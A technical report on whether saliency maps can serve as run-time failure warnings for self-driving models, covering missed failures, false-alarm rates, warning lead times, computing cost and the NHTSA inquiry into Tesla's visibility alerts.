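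Deep networks are not linear, but those that replace negative results with zero are linear in patches. As long as the same units stay switched on, the slopes stay the same. The four-pixel network can therefore produce two quite different steering angles with one map:

| Pixel brightness | Steering | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.3° | 5, 15, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 0.1, 1.0, 0.3, 0.8 | 15.55° | 5, 15, 0.5, 1.5 |

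If the road had not changed and 9.3° was still correct, the error on the second frame would be 6.25°. Mohseni and colleagues would have counted that error as unsafe, but the gradient map contains no sign of it.

VisualBackProp's score for the left half rises from 0.41 to 1, and its score for the right half falls from 1 to 0.58, because it uses the strength of the filter responses as well as which units are on. But the map would change in exactly the same way if the road had curved and 15.55° were correct.

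A real network has thousands of units, and some of them switch on or off between almost any two frames, so its gradient map is rarely constant. In the simulator, maps changed before many failures in bad weather and with mutants. The example shows only that a large error can occur without a large change in the map.

### A pedestrian the model ignores

If a driving model does not respond to a pedestrian standing in the road, changing the pedestrian's pixels does not change the output, so the gradient there is zero. The gradients everywhere else are the same as they would be if the road were empty. The saliency map is therefore that of an empty road, which is probably the most common kind in normal driving. An autoencoder trained on such maps would reconstruct it well and would not flag a failure.

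If the driving model ignores a pedestrian, the gradient map leaves the pedestrian out, even when nothing else in the scene indicates danger. An autoencoder for camera images would at least have the pedestrian in its input.

VisualBackProp could also mislead by highlighting a pedestrian the car doesn't brake for. This would happen if the convolutional layers responded to the pedestrian's outline but the fully connected layers didn't use it.

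Complete blindness to a pedestrian is an idealised case, but driving systems are more likely to miss some people than others. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Li and colleagues that found a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin.

A possible remedy is to run a separate object detector and raise an alarm when it finds a pedestrian that the map doesn't highlight. Kobayashi and Enomoto's wheelchair experiment gives this some support. They recorded 90 short drives around a course with a stop sign, and deliberately included two training drives with zigzags or a missed stop. A controller trained in the usual way failed to stop at the sign, and its map highlighted different regions from those the human driver used. A second controller, trained to give unusual examples less weight,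 stopped, and its map highlighted the sign.

However, the team noticed the difference because they knew which objects mattered. A novelty detector trained on the first controller's maps would have classified its neglect of the sign as normal. A separate detector would provide most of the protection itself, and it could also stop the car directly. If the detector and the controller learned from similar data, they may miss the same pedestrians.

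A missing highlight is ambiguous too, as Kim and Bansal found with the oncoming lanes. An alarm for missing highlights would also go off when the model had taken the object into account but the map didn't highlight it.

### The right car at the wrong speed

Saliency maps score how much each part of an image affects a model's output, but many driving errors don't come from relying on the wrong part. For example, a model may respond to the car ahead but estimate its speed incorrectly.

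PilotNet computes its steering from single frames. A similar model that also controlled speed might be driving at 80 km/h, 30 metres behind another car. If the car in front is also doing 80 km/h, the gap stays the same. If it is doing 40 km/h, the cars collide in 2.7 seconds. Apart from brake lights, a single frame can look the same in both situations, and then the saliency maps computed from it are the same too.

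Even if a model receives several frames and can measure speed, its saliency map may highlight the car ahead in every frame whether the network estimates 40 or 80 km/h, so the map may not reveal a wrong estimate. This sort of failure has occurred on a robot arm, where Darwish and colleagues' alarm missed some failed grasps.

Errors of speed and timing are also very common. Advani and colleagues found that the planner VAD's planned position three seconds ahead was more than a metre too far forward or back in 79.2 per cent of frames, but more than a metre off to the side in only 31.5 per cent. Most of the forward and backward errors are probably harmless. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a speed difference of 2.4 per cent is enough to put it a metre off. Still, a saliency map that explains only steering is unlikely to reveal errors of speed and timing.

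Engineers could compute a second map for the planned braking. This map might highlight the car ahead more strongly when the model plans to slow down, so a lack of stronger highlighting might serve as a warning. A radar that measures distance and closing speed would detect the same danger without a map.

### A wrong cue that is always on the map

In the recordings used for imitation learning, many things accompany the correct action without causing it. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model learns to rely on one of them. The usual example is a model whose camera can see a brake lamp on the dashboard. The lamp lights up whenever the human brakes, so the model can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the lamp is on. When the model drives by itself, the lamp doesn't light until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking.

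The lamp would be bright on this model's saliency map in training, in testing and in the seconds before a crash. A novelty detector would have learned to treat it as part of normal driving. The second premise fails here because the model's output depends on the lamp throughout. The car crashes because the lamp is no longer correlated with the correct action.

Published maps contain some of these doubtful cues. *Deep Steering* (2017) shows a VisualBackProp map from a steering model that highlights the silhouette of a valley, along with lane markings and nearby vehicles. The successful wheelchair controller relied partly on objects on a shelf to take a corner. Both cues may work well where the training data was recorded. If someone moved the shelf, the controller might steer towards its new position while the map highlighted the same objects as before. Removing the shelf would be more likely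 to trigger an alarm, because the map would lose its usual bright region.

The best defence is for engineers to inspect the maps before they let the model drive. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* notes that even maps from altered gradients have helped to find misleading correlations. A person who sees a brake lamp highlighted on a map will understand the problem at once. The valley is harder to interpret, because the map can't show whether the car would leave the road without it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists expecting causal answers from such methods as a standard mistake. To find out, the engineers would have to mask or shift the valley and measure how the steering changes. These checks are useful for debugging, but they don't warn the driver on the road.

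### Planners that rely on the car's own motion

Many driving models also receive the car's speed and recent movements. These strongly predict what a human driver will do next, because a driver's actions usually change slowly. Suppose the recordings contain a 30-second wait at a red light, filmed at ten frames per second. The rule that a stationary car stays stationary is right for 299 of the 300 frames. A model that learns this rule and ignores the light may never start moving again after it stops.

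A saliency map covers only the image, so it can't show that the model is mostly using something else. Consider a made-up model that combines its previous steering with a value computed from the camera:

steering = 0.9 × previous steering + 0.1 × camera value

The car enters a bend after a straight road. The camera part of the model correctly computes a steering angle of 20°, but the previous angle was 0°, so the model outputs 2°, an error of 18°. Every pixel's slope is a tenth of what it would be in a model that used only the camera, but the software removes this difference when it rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. The map therefore highlights the bend correctly even though the car goes nearly straight on.

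There is good evidence that planners take this shortcut on the nuScenes recordings, where the car's own motion is very informative. Advani and colleagues cite work on BEV-Planner, which found that end-to-end planners rely heavily on that motion, and work on AdaptiveAD, which attributes this reliance partly to designs that feed the motion data into the network too early. Neither studied saliency maps.

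A simple extension would compute slopes for the motion inputs too and leave them unscaled. Multiplying each slope by how much its input normally varies would then put pixels and speed on a common scale. In the example, if both inputs typically varied by 10°, previous steering would account for 9° of variation and the camera for 1°. Developers could use this comparison to reject the model, but it would make a poor run-time alarm for this model because the proportions are the same in every frame.

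### New towns and repainted roads

The third premise is that changes in the map before a failure look different from harmless ones. Bojarski and colleagues' maps show how much the highlights can vary with the type of road. PilotNet's map highlighted the lane lines and the lower edges of cars on a marked road, the parked cars on a street without markings, and the grass at the edge of another road. Bojarski and colleagues presented all three as sensible steering cues. The last two maps would be unfamiliar to a detector trained only on marked roads.

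Their test car's display also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although to their knowledge the training data contained no such vehicle, at least from that angle. They counted this as a success because the network appeared to have recognised an unfamiliar obstacle. A novelty detector could have raised an alarm based on the same highlighted area.

Ordinary changes in traffic have similar effects. When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles from a scene, their model's attention moved to a stop sign. In another scene, changing the traffic lights moved the model's attention from the lights to the vehicles ahead. A good driving model should shift its attention in these ways, and these shifts are about as large as they can be.

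A modest rise in all the scores is enough to make an alarm useless. If scores in the home town follow a bell curve and the alarm limit allows false alarms in 5 per cent of one-second windows, there is one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. If the scenery of a new town raises all the scores by one standard deviation, 26 per cent of safe windows exceed the limit, or about one every four seconds. By comparison, SelfOracle's false alarms on camera images only about tripled when simulated weather and light changed. No published study appears to have measured the false alarm rate of saliency maps in a new town.

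Saliency maps may well work better than images in a new town, because they leave out much of the scenery. In Bojarski and colleagues' first example, the map did not highlight a painted line from a pedestrian crossing. Engineers could also record some supervised driving in the new town and reset the limit for what counts as a normal map, but if the model drives badly there, its bad maps would then count as normal.

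Changing a novelty detector's alarm threshold doesn't help when the detector scores safe driving as more unusual than dangerous driving. This can happen at roadworks, where crews often paint temporary yellow lines across the permanent white ones. A model that correctly follows the yellow lines produces a saliency map with bright lines in unusual places. If the model instead follows the white lines towards the barriers, its map looks much the same as on any other day, so the detector would raise an alarm only when the model follows the correct lines.

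A predictor trained on recorded failures could learn that relying on white lines is dangerous when yellow ones are present, but only if the recordings include roadworks. The predictor would also need the camera image, because the saliency map may not show the yellow lines if the driving model ignores them.

### Evidence for each type of failure

In the table, "expected" means that the result follows from how the maps or the driving model work, but nobody appears to have tested it on a saliency-based warning system.

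| Situation | What the map shows | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault only in PilotNet's fully connected layers | VisualBackProp map of a given image stays the same | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
| Large error while the same units stay switched on | Gradient map stays the same | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
| Model ignores a pedestrian | Gradient map of an empty road | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
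| Model misjudges the speed of the car ahead | Car highlighted as usual | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
| Robot arm reaches for the right object but fails to grasp it | Normal attention | Missed failure | Shown by experiment in simulation, with attention weights and gradients |
| Model has always used a wrong cue | Same cue highlighted as always | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
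| Planner relies on the car's own motion | Normal map of the road | Missed failure | Reliance shown by experiment, effect on warnings expected from the mechanism |
| Model follows old lane markings through roadworks | Familiar map | Missed failure | Expected from the mechanism |
| Someone alters the image slightly and the output stays the same | Different map | False alarm | Change in the map shown by experiment on image classifiers, untested for driving alarms |
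| Model drives safely in a new town | Unfamiliar map | False alarm | Untested |

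## Turning a score into a warning in a moving car

To use a failure predictor on the road, engineers must choose the score that triggers an alarm and decide how the car responds. The computer must also compute each score early enough to leave time for that response. In the simulator studies of ThirdEye, the alarms never slowed the car or alerted a driver. Stocco et al. and Grewal et al. both left automatic recovery to future work.

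### False alarms per hour

An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so ThirdEye's limit of 5 per cent false alarms allows 180 an hour. The strictest limit that Grewal and colleagues tried, 0.001 per cent, allows about one every 28 hours.

These figures assume that the car drives continuously in the conditions used to set the limit, and that each window's score is independent of the one before. If the scores aren't independent, the average number of alarm windows stays the same, but they cluster. A stretch of road in deep shadow might trigger ten in a row, which the driver would experience as one long false alarm. The 180 windows could then amount to 18 alarms of ten seconds each.

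A stricter limit also lowers recall. The table shows by how much, using made-up scores that follow a bell curve and average three standard deviations higher before failures than in safe driving. A predictor with these scores would be very good, with an AUROC of 0.98. The last column assumes one failure every five hours, which at 100 km/h matches PilotNet's 500 km between human takeovers.

| Safe windows that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
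|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 an hour | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 36 an hour | 75% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 46% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | One every 2.8 hours | 24% | 12% |
| 0.001% | One every 28 hours | 10% | 36% |

At the 1 per cent limit, for example, five hours of driving produce 180 false alarms and on average 0.75 correct ones, so the precision is 0.75/180.75, or 0.4 per cent. At the loosest limit, even a predictor that caught every failure would be right only once in 901 warnings.

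The same calculation gives a rough idea of how the methods in the 2024 retest would perform on the road. ThirdEye caught 88 per cent of failures at its best limit of 5 per cent, and the ensemble of five networks caught 94 per cent at its best limit of 0.1 per cent. If these figures held in real driving with one failure every five hours, about 0.1 per cent of ThirdEye's warnings and 5 per cent of the ensemble's would be correct.

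Very strict limits are also hard to check. Grewal and colleagues set theirs using one normal simulator lap, only a few minutes long, for each group of tests. A limit that should raise a false alarm on one safe window in 100,000 therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond any score the team recorded. A car would have to drive for about 83 hours without a false alarm to confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

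Yu and colleagues found that the false alarm rate can miss its target on a modern driving model too. They adapted SelfOracle to Alpamayo 1.5, trained it on about 126,000 images of normal driving and set the alarm limit to target 5 per cent false alarms. One version flagged 16 of 91 safe plans, or 18 per cent, and 3 of 9 unsafe ones. A second version, with a variational autoencoder, flagged 3 of the safe plans and none of the unsafe ones. At the first version's rate, a driver would get about 630 false alarms an hour if the system checked every one-second window. Ordinary driving would probably trigger fewer, because the team chose the scenes for variety.

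One way to reduce false alarms is to require two alarms in a row. If windows were independent, this would cut a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent, or nine an hour, but it would also delay each warning by a second. Yu and colleagues tried the rule, on plans a tenth of a second apart, with their own monitor, which checks whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre the model described. Precision rose from 58 to 88 per cent, but recall fell from 88 to 60 per cent.

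This rule might help a saliency-based score less. Yu and colleagues' monitor used a language model whose answers were partly random, so the rule probably removed some false alarms because the model did not repeat them. Two saliency maps computed a tenth of a second apart come from nearly the same image, so a misleading shadow would usually affect both.

### Three seconds at 30 and 70 mph

A car travels 40 metres at 30 mph and 94 metres at 70 mph in three seconds, the longest lead time tested for ThirdEye. Stocco and colleagues considered that lead time enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, citing earlier work in the same simulator. They also cited studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, for which half a second to three seconds is enough. But a motor can tighten a belt much faster than a driver can look up, recognise the problem and steer.

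Suppose that the warning comes T seconds before the car reaches the danger, and that the car travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a. Braking takes v²/(2a) metres, so to stop in time the car must start braking within

T − v/(2a)

seconds of the warning. The table uses a three-second warning, with 6 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road and half that for a slippery one:

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 s | Braking distance, dry | Time before braking must start, dry | Time before braking must start, slippery |
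|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 40 m | 15 m | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 50 mph | 67 m | 42 m | 1.1 s | Too late |
| 70 mph | 94 m | 82 m | 0.4 s | Too late |

A car about to miss a bend may not need to stop, because steering or slowing down may be enough. But some of the three seconds may already have passed when the alarm sounds, because ThirdEye collects scores for a full window before comparing them with the limit. The alarm can therefore come up to a second after the first suspicious frame.

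Lead time may also shrink at higher speeds. The simulated car always drove at 30 mph. If its saliency maps changed because a bend came into view 40 metres ahead, a car doing 70 mph would reach the bend 1.3 seconds later.

### Drivers who get no warning

In a silent failure, the system misses a hazard and doesn't ask the driver to take over. This is especially dangerous in Level 2 automation, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He et al., 2026) measured how 48 drivers responded to such failures in a moving simulator.

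Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked car, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the steering wheel by more than 10° or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

When drivers took control, they had on average 1.1 seconds left before the collision. In 32 of the 218 events the researchers analysed, the driver didn't take over. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds less when the hazard was hidden at first. At 30 mph, a car covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is about its braking distance on a dry road.

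Wang and colleagues counted every takeover within the event as a success and skipped the rest of the scene, so their experiment didn't measure how many drivers would have avoided the collision. The participants, aged 23 to 42, had each practised with one silent failure beforehand. Ordinary drivers who don't expect a failure may do worse.

The 1.1 seconds is the time left before the collision, not the time drivers would take to react to an alarm, but it provides a rough standard for a failure predictor. If a warning came three seconds before the collision, a driver would have to take control within 1.9 seconds to have more time left than the drivers who got no warning. A slower response could still help drivers who would not have taken over without a warning.

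The study also tested displays projected onto the view of the road. One drew boxes around the objects the system had detected, another showed the planned path, and a third showed both. In a silent failure, the hazard had no box or the path ran through it, but no alarm sounded. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without a display did. The two displays that showed the path increased trust in the system, even though the system was failing.

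None of the displays had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. In a statistical model, they appeared to help indirectly by improving awareness. Wang and colleagues did not test saliency maps, but a map on the windscreen would have the same weakness as the boxes. To spot a pedestrian that the driving model has ignored, the driver would have to notice a missing highlight in time.

### Slowing or stopping automatically

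A car that responds by itself saves the driver's reaction time, which matters most at 70 mph, where braking must start within 0.4 seconds. However, the car then also responds to every false alarm. If a share p of the warnings is correct, a correct response prevents harm B and an unnecessary one causes harm C, responding is worthwhile only if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

With the made-up predictor above and the 0.1 per cent limit, p is 2.5 per cent, so B must be at least 39 times C. With the 5 per cent limit, B must be almost 1,000 times C. Easing off the accelerator could meet these conditions, but braking hard in front of a lorry probably would not.

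It therefore makes sense to use different limits for different responses. When Yu and colleagues set the strictest limit for their best type of monitor, 77 to 88 per cent of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 27 to 42 per cent of the plans that contradicted the model's description. They suggest such a limit for disruptive responses, such as switching to a fallback manoeuvre. With the loosest limit, their monitors caught at least 88.5 per cent of these plans, but fewer than half of the alarms were correct. They consider this limit suitable only for low-stakes responses, such as saving the plan for later review.

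Regulators already investigate cars that slow down for no apparent reason. In July 2026, Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had closed a four-year investigation, citing low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This suggests that occasional unnecessary slowing can be tolerable, but it provides little evidence about a car that slows down 180 times an hour.

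Judging by researchers' descriptions, standards for automated driving leave many of these choices to the developer. According to Stocco and colleagues, the 2019 version of ISO/PAS 21448 requires measures to reduce the risks from malfunctioning behaviour. They add that a highly automated car should have a monitor to detect emerging weaknesses in the system, and that the system should hand control to a human if the monitor detects unsafe conditions. Grewal and colleagues also allow for fail-safe mechanisms other than a human takeover, which a car needs if nobody on board is ready to drive. Neither description includes a maximum false alarm rate or a minimum lead time.

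### The cost of computing a map

In 2022, Stocco and colleagues doubted that uncertainty estimates would be fast enough for a moving car. The 2024 retest found instead that ThirdEye was by far the slowest method. Grewal and colleagues timed each method on 11,031 images using an eight-core desktop processor, without its graphics card:

| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
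| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms | 0.1 m |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 0.4 m |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms | 0.4 m |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms | 0.6 m |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 ms | 1.5 m |
| ThirdEye, if 105 times the ensemble of 5 | about 260 ms | 8 m |
| ThirdEye, if 105 times the ensemble of 50 | about 1,900 ms | 58 m |

The last two rows are calculations, because the paper reports only that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than "Deep Ensembles" and doesn't specify which ensemble it means. At 260 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye could process about four images a second. At 1,900 milliseconds, the computation would take almost two thirds of a three-second warning.

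The ensemble of five is the more likely reference. Each network in the ensemble of 50 took about 0.35 milliseconds per image. Each of ThirdEye's SmoothGrad maps needs 20 gradients, and computing a gradient takes roughly as long as three ordinary runs of the network, so a map should take about 60 runs, or 21 milliseconds. The lower figure for ThirdEye is 12 times this estimate, and the higher one is almost 90 times.

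If the estimate is roughly right, much of ThirdEye's time went on software overhead, and a more efficient program could make it several times faster with the same 20 copies. Using fewer copies would save time only to the extent that the time depends on their number. If the time were fully proportional to the number of copies, five copies would take about 66 milliseconds and a single gradient 13 milliseconds. Even the single gradient would take five times as long as the ensemble of five. Using five copies instead of 20 would also double the random variation in the maps, making the frame-change score less reliable.

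VisualBackProp could probably close most of the gap in computing time. It reuses the driving model's feature maps, so it should take less time than one extra run of the network, though nobody appears to have timed it on the same processor. A reconstruction score would also need an autoencoder, which accounted for most of SelfOracle's 13 milliseconds. Stocco and colleagues tested only SmoothGrad maps, so ThirdEye's results may not hold for VisualBackProp.

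A graphics card could also change the ranking, since it can compute many gradients in parallel. The memory figures are even less useful for estimating what a car would need. ThirdEye used 7.3 GB and SelfOracle 27.6 GB, although a single driving model takes up only 4.7 MB. Most of that memory use probably came from the way the test programs loaded their data.

The memory and computation needed grow quickly with the size of the driving model. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. An ensemble of five models that size would need five times the memory and five runs for every plan, while SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies of the input would need the equivalent of about 60 runs. Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with a planner that makes ten plans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each check. The fastest version of their best monitor took 102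 milliseconds. Another version, which used a large language model, took 3.75 seconds, longer than the lead time in the ThirdEye experiments.

### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver assistance system, already has a run-time monitor meant to detect when fog, glare or dust impairs the cameras and to alert the driver. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after a Tesla using it struck and killed a pedestrian.

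Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, states that by 22 March 2026 NHTSA had raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla later updated the monitor, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

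The inquiry also covers how the warning reaches the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August. The investigation was still open in late July.

A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false, and false alerts add up in a fleet of this size. Even with monitors set to the strictest limit in the 2024 retest, the 3.2 million cars would produce about 115,000 false alerts a day if each drove for an hour daily.

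The crashes show the need for a better warning, but saliency maps may not be the best way to provide it. Fog and glare are visible in the camera image, so a program could detect them there without a map. NHTSA also found that in each crash the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A map might change when the system loses a vehicle it was following, but a gradient map does not show a vehicle the driving model never responded to.

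The published accounts of the inquiry don't describe how Tesla's monitor works, so it is unclear whether the monitor uses anything like a saliency map. NVIDIA has said it displayed VisualBackProp maps in a test car, but its engineers used them for debugging and did not connect them to an alarm.
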